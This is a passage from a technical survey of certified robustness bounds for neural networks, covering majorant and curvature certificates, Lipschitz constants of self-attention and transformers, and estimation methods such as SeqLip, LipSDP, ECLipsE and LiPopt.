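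The equations also assume that the boundary is smooth. Suppose the scores are x₂² and x₁³, which tie along a curve with a sharp point at the origin. The nearest tie to (−1, 0) is that sharp point, at distance 1. The gradient of B is zero there, and the equations have no real solutions, so a program that relied on them alone would certify every radius. A complete method must also check the points where the gradient is zero.

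A network with s hidden layers and activation tᵏ computes a polynomial of degree kˢ, so deeper networks have higher degrees. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, the formula holds with kˢ in place of k and q equal to the number of inputs. Narrower layers reduce the Euclidean distance degree, but Alexandr and colleagues have no general formula for them and calculated individual cases. A network with three inputs, hidden layers of three and two units and quadratic activations has a Euclidean distance degree of 36, compared with 52 for a typical polynomial of the same degree. With cubic activations it rises to 333. The inputs in these deep examples have at most five entries, far fewer than the number of pixels in an image. Alexandr and colleagues also found that a simplified attention layer, whose output is a cubic polynomial, has lower Euclidean distance degrees than a typical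 cubic.

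## Smooth activations and attention

Activations such as tanh and the sigmoid are not polynomials, but near zero each of them equals a power series, which has a term for every degree:

σ(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³ + …

### Majorant series

The binomial bound for finite sums carries over one degree at a time. If |x| = r and |δ| ≤ ε, the degree-k term changes by at most |a_k|((r + ε)ᵏ − rᵏ). Adding up all the degrees gives

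|σ(x + δ) − σ(x)| ≤ F(r + ε) − F(r), where F(t) = |a₀| + |a₁|t + |a₂|t² + …

The function F is the majorant of σ. The bound holds as long as r + ε is below the radius of convergence, the distance from zero within which the series has a finite sum.

The series for tanh is t − t³/3 + 2t⁵/15 − …. Making every sign positive gives the series for tan. The table compares the resulting bound with the Lipschitz bound for a move from 1 to 1.1.

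| Activation | Majorant | Radius of convergence | Majorant bound | Lipschitz bound | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exponential | eᵗ | none needed | 0.286 | none | 0.286 |
| sine | sinh t | none needed | 0.160 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| tanh | tan t | π/2 | 0.407 | 0.1 | 0.039 |
| sigmoid | ½ + ½ tan(t/2) | π | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.019 |

The exponential function's power series has only positive coefficients, so its majorant bound is exact. The Lipschitz method gives no bound for the exponential because it has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line. For tanh, the majorant bound is ten times the true change and four times the Lipschitz bound.

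The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²t, which falls as t grows from zero, while the slope of its majorant, tan, is 1 + tan²t, which rises. Tanh flattens out because Taylor terms of different orders cancel, and taking absolute values of the coefficients removes that cancellation. The majorant bound for tanh is therefore never smaller than the Lipschitz bound. The same is true of every activation that is steepest at zero, because its majorant starts with that slope and gets steeper.

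As r + ε approaches π/2, the bound for tanh grows without limit, although tanh stays between −1 and 1 for real inputs. This is because the derivation of the majorant bound also works for complex inputs, so the bound has to cover them, and tanh(it) = i tan t grows without limit as t approaches π/2. Along the imaginary axis, the alternating signs in the Taylor series cancel and the terms of all orders add up. For example, moving from i to 1.1i changes tanh by 0.407 in absolute value.

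Larger weights shrink the region where the Taylor series converges. The series for tanh(wx) converges only when |x| is below π/(2|w|), which is 0.157 for a weight of 10. *HOPE* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expands trained networks into Taylor polynomials to make them easier to interpret, and attributes divergence to large weights because the k-th derivative contains k-th powers of the weights. But weight size alone doesn't explain the divergence, since the derivatives of sin(wx) contain the same powers and its series converges everywhere. The k-th derivative of tanh also grows roughly as fast as k!, which cancels the k! in the denominator of the Taylor series.

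Depth further shrinks the region where the majorant is finite. For two tanh neurons in a row, each with weight 1, the majorant is tan(tan t), which is finite only for t below 1.004. At r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the majorant gives no bound, while the product bound is 0.1.

### Keeping the exact derivatives at the input

Recentring a polynomial on the input x preserved the cancellation between degrees, and the equivalent for a smooth network is its Taylor series at x. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) use this series in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* to write the change in a class's score as a sum over orders. The first-order term is at most ε times the norm of the gradient, and the second-order term is at most ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. They measured this norm and eigenvalue to find out why adding random noise to an adversarial image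 often restores the correct label, and found that the network is unusually sensitive near adversarial images.

The first two terms are useful for this kind of diagnosis, but they are not a guarantee. At x = −2, tanh has a slope of 0.071 and a second derivative of 0.136. For a move of 2, the two terms add up to 0.41, but tanh rises by 0.96 because it is much steeper near zero than at −2.

A guaranteed bound must account for everything the sum leaves out. Taylor's theorem does this by keeping the exact derivatives at x up to some order and replacing the next derivative with its largest absolute value between x and x + δ. For tanh, the second derivative never exceeds 0.770 in absolute value and the third never exceeds 2. These limits give much better bounds for the move from 1 to 1.1.

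| Method | Bound on the change in tanh |
|---|---|
| Majorant | 0.407 |
| Lipschitz constant | 0.1 |
| Slope at 1, plus largest second derivative | 0.0458 |
| First two derivatives at 1, plus largest third derivative | 0.0391 |
| True change | 0.0389 |

Xiao and colleagues derive such remainder bounds of any order for networks with one input. They warn that the bounds hold only if the derivatives are computed accurately enough, which limited computer precision may prevent. The number of derivatives is also a problem for networks with many inputs. A single score for a 784-pixel image has 784 first derivatives but over 300,000 distinct second derivatives. Certification methods therefore usually keep only the gradient at x and bound the remainder using the curvature.

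### A certificate from gradient and curvature

Let g(x) be the winning class's score minus the score of one rival, and let m be its value at x. Moving along the straight line from x to x + δ gives

g(x + δ) = m + ∇g(x)·δ + ∫₀¹ (∇g(x + tδ) − ∇g(x))·δ dt

Let G be the norm of the gradient at x, and let M be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which measures curvature. By the time the path has covered a fraction t of its length, the gradient has changed by at most Mtε. The integral is then at most Mε²/2, and so

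g(x + δ) ≥ m − Gε − Mε²/2

The right-hand side is positive as long as ε is smaller than

(−G + √(G² + 2Mm)) / M

For m = 0.5, G = 1 and M = 4, this radius is 0.309. With several rivals, the certificate is the smallest of their radii.

If the curvature M approaches zero, the radius approaches m/G, the exact distance for a linear classifier. If the gradient is zero at x, the radius is √(2m/M), which is 0.5 in this example. For a quadratic score, the method gives as large a radius as recentring. The earlier classifier with scores 4 and x₁² + 4x₂² has m = 3, G = 2 and M = 8 at the input (1, 0), and the formula gives the same radius of 0.651.

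*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives this formula for every p-norm, with the gradient measured in the dual norm. An earlier method by Singla and Feizi needed an iterative optimisation for each image. The formula needs only the image's scores and one gradient per rival class, because M can be a single number for the whole network.

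The curvature certificate is not always the better one. If g has Lipschitz constant L, the Lipschitz radius is m/L. Entesari and colleagues give the condition for the curvature radius to be at least as large, which for a single rival simplifies to

M ≤ 2L(L − G)/m

In the example, this requires L to be at least 1.618. The curvature certificate therefore helps when the network is much flatter at x than at its steepest point and its slope changes slowly. If x lies where the network is steepest, L = G and the curvature certificate cannot improve on a Lipschitz certificate.

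The same inequality can prove that an adversarial example exists. A step of length ε in the direction that lowers g fastest reduces it to at most m − Gε + Mε²/2. If this is negative for some ε, the class must change within that distance. With G = 1 and M = 4 as before but a smaller margin of m = 0.1, the distance to the decision boundary is at least 0.085 and at most 0.138. With m = 0.5, the inequality gives no upper limit, because the curvature could turn g upwards again before it reaches zero.

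### Bounding curvature layer by layer

The certificate needs an upper bound on M. Entesari and colleagues build one from the layers, much as the product bound does for L. Suppose that h(x) = f(g(x)), where g now stands for the earlier layers and f for the next one. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of h is the product of the two Jacobians:

Dh(x) = Df(g(x)) Dg(x)

Changing x to y alters both factors. Changing them one at a time, as in the telescoping bound, gives two terms. One contains the change in Dg multiplied by Df, and the other contains the change in Df multiplied by Dg. If L_f and L_g are the Lipschitz constants of the two functions and M_f and M_g those of their Jacobians, then

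M_h ≤ L_f M_g + M_f L_g²

The square appears because the earlier layers both stretch the distance between the two inputs of f and multiply the Jacobian of f.

For a single layer σ(Wx), the Jacobian is W with each row multiplied by the slope of σ at that neuron. A perturbation of size ε moves a neuron's weighted sum by at most ε times the length of its row. The slope of tanh changes by at most 0.770 times as much as the weighted sum, so

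M ≤ 0.770 × ‖W‖ × (length of the longest row of W)

For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), both norms are √2 and the bound is 1.54.

The squared term makes curvature bounds grow faster with depth than the product bound. With six layers, each with Lipschitz constant 2 and curvature 1, the product bound is 64 but the curvature bound is 2,016. If every layer is instead 1-Lipschitz, the curvature bound is the sum of the layers' curvatures, which is 6. Entesari and colleagues recommend 1-Lipschitz layers for this reason.

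They also tighten the bound by using an anchored constant, which fixes one of the two points in the definition of the Lipschitz constant at the input x. The integral above involves only differences between the gradient at x and gradients at other points, so M need not cover pairs that don't include x. For tanh at x = 2, a line from that point to any other point on the curve has a slope of at most 0.582, while the ordinary Lipschitz constant is 1. On networks trained on handwritten digits, anchoring clearly lowered both the Lipschitz and the curvature bounds.

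### Results of curvature-based certification

To get small curvature, Entesari and colleagues added the curvature bound to the training loss as a penalty. They compared the resulting networks on CIFAR-10 with two existing methods, CRM and SLL. CRM trains networks to have large certified radii based on Lipschitz bounds. SLL builds the network from 1-Lipschitz layers. The last three columns show certified robust accuracy for Euclidean perturbations.

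| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six convolutional and two fully connected layers | CRM | 58.6% | 36.3% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| | Curvature penalty | 61.2% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 17.0% |
| Six fully connected layers | CRM | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| 1-Lipschitz layers | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
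| | SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The curvature penalty improved every result for the first two architectures. In the 1-Lipschitz network, it raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by four percentage points. The table compares whole training methods, so it does not separate the effect of a better certificate from that of a smoother network. The first two networks do need more than standard training, which left them with no certified images at these radii.

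In another experiment, Entesari and colleagues used the proof that adversarial examples exist to put an upper bound on certified accuracy. A six-layer network classified 56.19% of the test images correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 47.16% at ε = 36/255. They proved that 645 of the 10,000 images were correctly classified but not robust at that radius, so the true robust accuracy is at most 49.74%. An ordinary PGD attack had already given a tighter upper bound of 48.46%, but the proof doesn't require a search for adversarial examples.

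Curvature certificates do not work for ReLU networks. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still have gradients that differ by 1, which means no finite M can bound the curvature.

Replacing ReLU with a close smooth approximation does not help much. As β grows, log(1 + e^(βt))/β approaches ReLU, but its slope has Lipschitz constant β/4, so a closer approximation has larger curvature. The slope must be Lipschitz, but the function does not need a second derivative everywhere. Entesari and colleagues give the example of ELU, which equals t for positive t and α(eᵗ − 1) for negative t. This example works only for α = 1, because otherwise the slope jumps at zero, as it does in ReLU.

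### Attention without softmax

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need a different analysis because their layers multiply inputs together. A transformer processes a sequence of n tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, each represented by a vector xᵢ. An attention layer first computes a score for every pair of tokens,

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀAxⱼ

where A is a matrix of weights. The softmax function then turns the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1:

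Pᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / (e^(sᵢ₁) + … + e^(sᵢₙ))

The output for token i is the weighted average Σⱼ PᵢⱼVxⱼ, where V is another matrix of weights.

If a layer uses the scores directly as weights, without softmax, its output is Σⱼ (xᵢᵀAxⱼ)Vxⱼ. Every term contains three input factors, so the layer is a polynomial of degree 3. This is the simplified attention layer that Alexandr and colleagues studied with exact distances to the decision boundary. The norm of its coefficient tensor is at most ‖A‖‖V‖, using spectral norms for the matrices and the Euclidean length of the whole sequence for the input. The binomial bound is therefore

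‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖V‖ ((r + ε)³ − r³)

The bound is exact for a single token with one entry, where the layer computes a multiple of x³. A sequence of n tokens, each of length R, has a combined length of r = R√n, so the first-order part of the bound, 3‖A‖‖V‖r²ε, is proportional to n.

### Why softmax attention has no Lipschitz constant

Luo and colleagues prove that softmax alone has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, correcting a value of 1 in earlier work. But in self-attention, the scores softmax receives are products of inputs, and its output multiplies the inputs again. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the complete layer has no Lipschitz constant on the whole input space in any p-norm, unless its weights are trivially zero.

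Three tokens with one entry each are enough to see why. Let the tokens be (0, s, −s) and set A = V = 1. The first token is zero, so all its scores are zero and it gives every token the weight 1/3. Its output is the average of the three tokens, which is zero. If the first token now increases slightly, the weight of s rises and the weight of −s falls. The slope of the first output with respect to its own token is

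1/3 + 2s²/3

The 1/3 comes from the token's own share of the average. The second term is the variance of the three tokens and comes from the changing weights. At s = 10 the slope is 67, and moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.76. The slope has no upper bound because s can be arbitrarily large.

This extreme sensitivity occurs only in a narrow range of inputs. If the first token is 1 instead of 0, with s still 10, softmax gives almost all the weight to s and the slope drops to about 0.009. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) prove a general version in *How Smooth Is Attention?*. For a fixed number of tokens and very large inputs, the local constant stays below a multiple of √n that does not depend on the inputs' size, except for a negligible set of configurations. A certificate must still cover those configurations if the perturbation can reach them.

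### Bounds on bounded inputs

On bounded inputs a constant does exist. If no token is longer than R, Castin and colleagues prove that it is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

For fixed R, this grows in proportion to √n. That rate is unavoidable for moderate sequence lengths, because many tokens can give most of their attention weight to the same token. If all n tokens attend to one token and it moves, all n outputs move, and the combined change is √n times as long as each individual change. In a very long sequence with bounded tokens, no single token can receive most of the weight, so the growth stops.

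For that situation, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) quotes a bound by Geshkovski and colleagues that does not depend on n:

‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^(2‖A‖R²)

With ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = R = 1, the length-independent bound is 29.6, and the bound of Castin and colleagues is smaller for sequences of up to 58 tokens. Doubling R raises the length-independent bound to almost 39,000, so it is the smaller of the two only for sequences longer than about 7.7 million tokens. Castin and colleagues constructed inputs for which the constant grows exponentially with R², so a better proof could reduce the exponent only by a constant factor.

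For the tokens (0, 10, −10), the Jacobian's norm is about 67, while the bound of Castin and colleagues for three tokens of length up to 10 is 625. Luo and colleagues list a sharper formula by Yudin and colleagues (2025), which uses the actual attention weights and gives 134. This formula applies to the Jacobian at one input, so a certificate would need the formula's largest value over all perturbed inputs.

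Luo and colleagues also list a formula by Hu and colleagues (2024) that cannot be right as printed. The bound it gives approaches zero as the inputs shrink, but with a single token the layer returns Vx, whose Lipschitz constant is ‖V‖ however small x is.

Castin and colleagues also measured local constants in two pretrained language models, BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary text the constant grew roughly as n^(1/4), so it roughly doubled when the sequence was 16 times as long. They then constructed inputs to the attention layers for which the constant grew as √n, so the same increase in length would quadruple it. GPT-2 uses masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and they prove similar bounds for this version.

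In practice, normalisation layers keep the tokens bounded by rescaling each one just before attention, so R depends only on the normalisation layer's weights, as Castin and colleagues note. But dividing a short vector by its length magnifies small changes. For example, it sends 0.001 and −0.001 to 1 and −1, which are 1,000 times further apart. Brau and colleagues note that layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of a token's entries, similarly becomes arbitrarily steep as that spread approaches zero. Software usually limits the steepness by adding a small constant to the variance before taking the square root. With a typical value of 10⁻⁵, the layer can still magnify a change by a factor of 316. A bound for the whole transformer has to include this factor.

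### Redesigned attention

Kim and colleagues removed the need for bounded inputs by changing the attention score. Their L2 attention replaces the product of two tokens with the negative squared distance between them, after multiplying both by the same weight matrix. With unit weights and the tokens (0, s, −s), distant tokens get almost no weight in the first token's output. The slope of that output peaks at about 1.65, near s = 1.35, and is back to 1 at s = 10.

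Kim and colleagues show that if the layer uses two arbitrary matrices for the two tokens, it again has no Lipschitz constant. When it uses the same matrix for both, they prove a Euclidean bound that grows roughly as √n log n. For 1,000 tokens, with one-entry heads and all weight norms equal to 1, the bound is about 590. It holds for inputs of any size but is still large for a single layer.

LipsFormer changes more of the transformer. According to Brau and colleagues, it computes attention scores from the angle between tokens instead of their dot product, replaces layer normalisation with a version that only subtracts the mean, and scales down what each block adds to its input. These changes do not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant for the trained network, because LipsFormer does not constrain the weight matrices during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) add in *Training Transformers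 with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that its published code sets a small stabilising constant to zero, which may leave the network with no Lipschitz bound.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) makes each attention layer a step of gradient descent. The layers are 1-Lipschitz on a bounded set of inputs if the step size suits that set.

### Transformers with enforced constants

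Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers while keeping the norm of every weight matrix below a chosen limit. They also modified attention and the skip connections to keep the bound finite. For instance, if φ is 1-Lipschitz, replacing x + φ(x) with a weighted average of x and φ(x) lowers the bound on the block's Lipschitz constant from 2 to 1.

One of their methods for limiting the weights, the spectral soft cap, applies polynomials to the whole matrix. Replacing W by W − αWWᵀW changes each singular value σ to σ − ασ³ without computing the singular values. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.9, while one of 0.1 barely changes. A second polynomial then corrects part of the unwanted shrinkage. The researchers combine this with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so they can calculate how much shrinkage keeps the weights under the limit.

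A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy in predicting Shakespeare's text. The researchers then trained models with 145 million weights on internet text.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 39.4% |
| Tight limit on the weights | below 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser limit on the weights | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for certification, because dividing any realistic margin by it gives a radius of practically zero. Newhouse and colleagues got it by adding and multiplying the constants of the model's parts, as in the product bound, so the model may be much less sensitive than the bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Such small values suggest that the model stays far from the worst case on typical text, but they don't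 limit how far a chosen perturbation could move the output. The constrained models also trained stably without layer normalisation, which ordinary transformers rely on.

Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider existing Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids the difficulty by leaving out attention, though it borrows other design ideas from transformers. To move information between positions in an image, it multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts them, and multiplies by the matrix's transpose. None of these steps can lengthen a vector, so the operation is 1-Lipschitz for every input. This allowed the designers to scale certified image classifiers to more than a billion weights.

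## Tighter estimates of the Lipschitz constant

The product bound is loose because it ignores how a network's layers interact. For a trained network, more computation can remove some of this looseness.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

At almost every input, each neuron of a ReLU network has slope 0 or 1, and the Jacobian is

W_N D_{N−1} W_{N−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁

where the diagonal matrix D_ℓ holds the slopes of layer ℓ. In the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this product over all patterns of slopes that some input produces. A network with 100 hidden neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns.

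Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the constant is NP-hard even with two weight layers. The difficulty already appears in the network

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x)

with linearly independent weight vectors. Its gradient is s₁w₁ + … + sₙwₙ, where sᵢ is the slope of neuron i, and every combination of zeros and ones occurs at some input. Computing the constant therefore means finding the subset of the vectors with the longest sum. The squared length of the sum is a convex quadratic function of the slopes, and maximising such functions over a cube is a known NP-hard problem. Luo and colleagues add that Jordan and Dimakis proved that even approximating the constant is hard, under a standard assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems.

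Most practical methods avoid working out which patterns can occur by letting every slope take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The maximum over all such choices of slopes is an upper bound on the true constant, but it is still hard to compute, so the methods approximate it.

Scaman and Virmaux's own method, SeqLip, maximises over the slopes of one activation layer at a time and multiplies the results. This improves on the product bound, which is exact only if each matrix's longest output, after passing through the activation, points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Consecutive matrices rarely line up this way, and the activation has limited power to align them because it can only shrink individual entries. For random directions in a high-dimensional space, the best choice of slopes achieves an alignment of only 1/π. If each matrix also stretches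 one direction far more than the rest, SeqLip's bound is smaller than the product bound by a factor of about π per activation layer, or almost 100 for a network with five weight layers.

The improvement was smaller for trained networks. The next table shows results for networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With so few inputs, a grid search finds the true Lipschitz constant almost exactly.

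| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

For a ten-layer network, SeqLip's estimate was eight times smaller than the product bound but still 144 times too large. For AlexNet, the product bound was 36.2 million and SeqLip's estimate was 5.45 million. For large layers, SeqLip searches for the best slopes greedily and may stop below the maximum, so the AlexNet estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound.

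### LipSDP

Kuang and colleagues use a network with two neurons to show what a better method can exploit:

f(x) = σ(μx) − σ(λx), with μ > λ > 0

The slope of f is μ times one activation slope minus λ times another. If activation slopes can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the slope of f can reach μ + λ. But ReLU and tanh never decrease, so their slopes lie between 0 and 1. The two terms then have opposite signs, and the slope of f is at most μ in absolute value.

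Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turn this observation into a general method called LipSDP. Suppose a perturbation changes a neuron's input by a and its output by b. If the slope is between 0 and 1, then b lies between 0 and a, and so

b(a − b) ≥ 0

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative number, its multiplier, and adds them up to prove a bound on the output. For μ = 3 and λ = 1, the neurons' inputs change by 3δ and δ. Call the changes in their outputs b₁ and b₂. With multipliers 2 and 6,

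9δ² − (b₁ − b₂)² = 2b₁(3δ − b₁) + 6b₂(δ − b₂) + (3δ − b₁ − b₂)² + 4b₂²

No term on the right-hand side can be negative, so the output change b₁ − b₂ is at most 3|δ|. This proves that μ = 3 is a Lipschitz bound.

In a larger network, a computer has to find the multipliers. The proof works if a quadratic expression is never negative, which holds exactly when its symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The entries of this matrix depend linearly on the multipliers and on the square of the Lipschitz bound. Minimising the bound while keeping the eigenvalues nonnegative is therefore a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem that standard software can solve.

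LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier for each neuron. LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, which makes it faster but looser. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds an inequality for each pair of neurons:

(b₁ − b₂)((a₁ − a₂) − (b₁ − b₂)) ≥ 0

This inequality is false in general. If both inputs rise by 1 while one ReLU is on and the other is off, then a₁ − a₂ = 0 and b₁ − b₂ = 1, and the left-hand side is −1. LipSDP-Network can therefore return a number below the true constant. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids the problem by leaving out the pairwise inequalities.

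Fazlyab and colleagues report that their bounds for networks trained on handwritten digits almost coincide with the true constants. They base this on a comparison with ‖W_N ⋯ W₁‖, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. But this norm is the constant for a network with every neuron on, and there may be no input that turns them all on. For the identity network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the norm is 2, while the true constant is 1. The comparison does show that LipSDP is close to the best possible bound that ignores biases, since large enough biases could switch every neuron on.

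On networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 neurons and 12 minutes for 3,000. It also took about 12 minutes on a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, but the researchers had to split that network into five-layer parts and multiply the parts' bounds. Each split brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. Converting this bound to one for ℓ∞ perturbations of a 784-pixel image multiplies it by √784 = 28.

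### Splitting the program by layer

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, replace LipSDP's single large condition with a chain of small ones. They measure the change u after each layer by a weighted squared length uᵀM_ℓu, where M_ℓ is a matrix that the method computes. It starts with the ordinary length, M₀ = I, and continues with

M_ℓ = Λ_ℓ − ¼ Λ_ℓ W_ℓ M_{ℓ−1}⁻¹ W_ℓᵀ Λ_ℓ

where Λ_ℓ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers. As long as every M_ℓ has only positive eigenvalues, the weighted length of a change never grows from one hidden layer to the next. After the last weight matrix, the Lipschitz bound is the square root of ‖W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ‖.

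For given multipliers, the chain is equivalent to LipSDP's large condition, so splitting that condition loses no precision. ECLipsE can still lose some precision because it chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, by solving a small semidefinite program that takes only the next weight matrix into account.

A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a formula instead. It sets every multiplier in layer ℓ to 2/s, where s = ‖W_ℓ M_{ℓ−1}⁻¹ W_ℓᵀ‖. The eigenvalues of M_ℓ then lie between 1/s and 2/s. ECLipsE-Fast is therefore never worse than the product bound, which it would reproduce if the eigenvalues all equalled 1/s at every layer. It improves on that bound by at most a factor of √2 per hidden layer, which it would reach if they all equalled 2/s.

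Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on random networks with 80 neurons per layer and a limit of 15 minutes. LipSDP-Neuron failed to finish at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast both finished at 100. Width is a greater obstacle than depth. With 50 layers and a limit of 30 minutes, ECLipsE failed at 300 neurons per layer, but ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds for 1,000 neurons per layer. For n layers of m neurons, the estimated amount of computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast.

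*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth and that newer variants often give tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast.

### Rescaling neurons

Part of the improvement over the product bound has a simpler explanation. For every positive α,

ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z)

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the product bound. Kuang and colleagues note that a bad choice of α can make the bound arbitrarily large, so a good choice may make it smaller.

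In the example with μ = 3 and λ = 1, the incoming weights are (3, 1) and the outgoing weights are (1, −1). The product of their lengths is √10 × √2 ≈ 4.47. Rescaling the second neuron by √3 changes the weights to (3, √3) and (1, −1/√3), and the product falls to 4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no rescaling can make it smaller. This minimum equals μ + λ, the bound that does not use monotonicity.

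The same trick works for activations such as tanh, even though rescaling a tanh neuron would change the function. The slopes form a diagonal matrix D, and diagonal matrices can change places in a product. For any diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries,

W₂ D W₁ = (W₂Λ⁻¹) D (ΛW₁)

so ‖W₂Λ⁻¹‖ ‖ΛW₁‖ is a valid bound whenever the slopes lie between −1 and 1.

Writing ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2 lowers the bound from 4 to 3. The z/2 part is linear, so it contributes ½‖W₂W₁‖ = 1. The |z|/2 part has Lipschitz constant 1/2, so it contributes half the rescaled product, or 2. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes this kind of split as an intermediate step between the product bound and LipSDP. Here, combined with rescaling, it gives the same value as LipSDP-Neuron.

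| Method | Bound for σ(3x) − σ(x) |
|---|---|
| Product bound | 4.47 |
| Product bound after rescaling | 4 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 3.46 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 3.24 |
| LipSDP-Neuron and ECLipsE | 3 |
| True constant with ReLU | 2 |

Kuang and colleagues also report how long each improvement took on the small digit network described earlier, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time |
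|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not given |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

They conclude that rescaling accounts for more than half of the semidefinite method's advantage. In absolute terms this is right, since rescaling provides 4.84 of the total reduction of 8.90, or 54%. But the bound is a product, so ratios are a better measure. Rescaling tightens it by a factor of 1.22 and ECLipsE by 1.50, which makes rescaling's share just under half on a logarithmic scale. These figures come from a single small network. Kuang and colleagues also report that the gap almost disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, but they give no figures.

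Rescaling has a practical advantage too. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early costs only tightness.

### LiPopt

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, treat the slopes as variables in a polynomial. For a network with one output, the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient, so it is at most the maximum of

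t · (W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ ⋯ D_{N−1} W_Nᵀ)

over all vectors t of norm 1 and all slopes between 0 and 1. Each term contains one entry of t and one slope from every hidden layer, so the polynomial's degree equals the number of weight layers.

For the two-neuron example with t = 1, the polynomial is 3s₁ − s₂. An identity proves that it never exceeds 3:

3 − (3s₁ − s₂) = 3(1 − s₁) + s₂

The right-hand side cannot be negative when both slopes lie between 0 and 1. LiPopt searches for proofs of this form, in which the bound minus the polynomial is a sum of products of factors like sᵢ and 1 − sᵢ, with nonnegative coefficients. Finding the smallest bound with such a proof is a linear program. Allowing products of higher degree never loosens the bound, which converges to the polynomial's maximum as the degree grows.

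The linear programs grow quickly. For handwritten digits and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the general method has 1.5 million unknown coefficients in degree 2 and 930 million in degree 3. Many networks have few connections, which Latorre and colleagues use to reduce these numbers. They tested a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons after removing 95% of its weights. The table gives bounds for one score under ℓ∞ perturbations.

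| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest gradient at 50,000 random inputs (lower bound) | 84.2 |
| LiPopt, degree 4 | 88.3 |
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite relaxation of the same polynomial | 98.8 |
| Product bound | 691.5 |

The true constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3, so the degree-4 bound is at most 5% too large. The product bound is about eight times too large.

### Biases and local bounds

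None of these global bounds uses the biases. In the example above, ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 2 because both neurons switch on at zero. Adding a bias to get ReLU(3x + 3) − ReLU(x) raises the constant to 3, because only the first neuron is on between −1 and 0. A method that ignores biases must therefore give a bound of at least 3 for both networks.

Kuang and colleagues object that such methods can be arbitrarily loose, as in the earlier networks whose neurons cancel completely, and that the looseness can grow exponentially with depth. They are right about the worst case. But LiPopt's degree-4 bound also ignores biases, and on the pruned digit network this loosened the bound by at most 5%.

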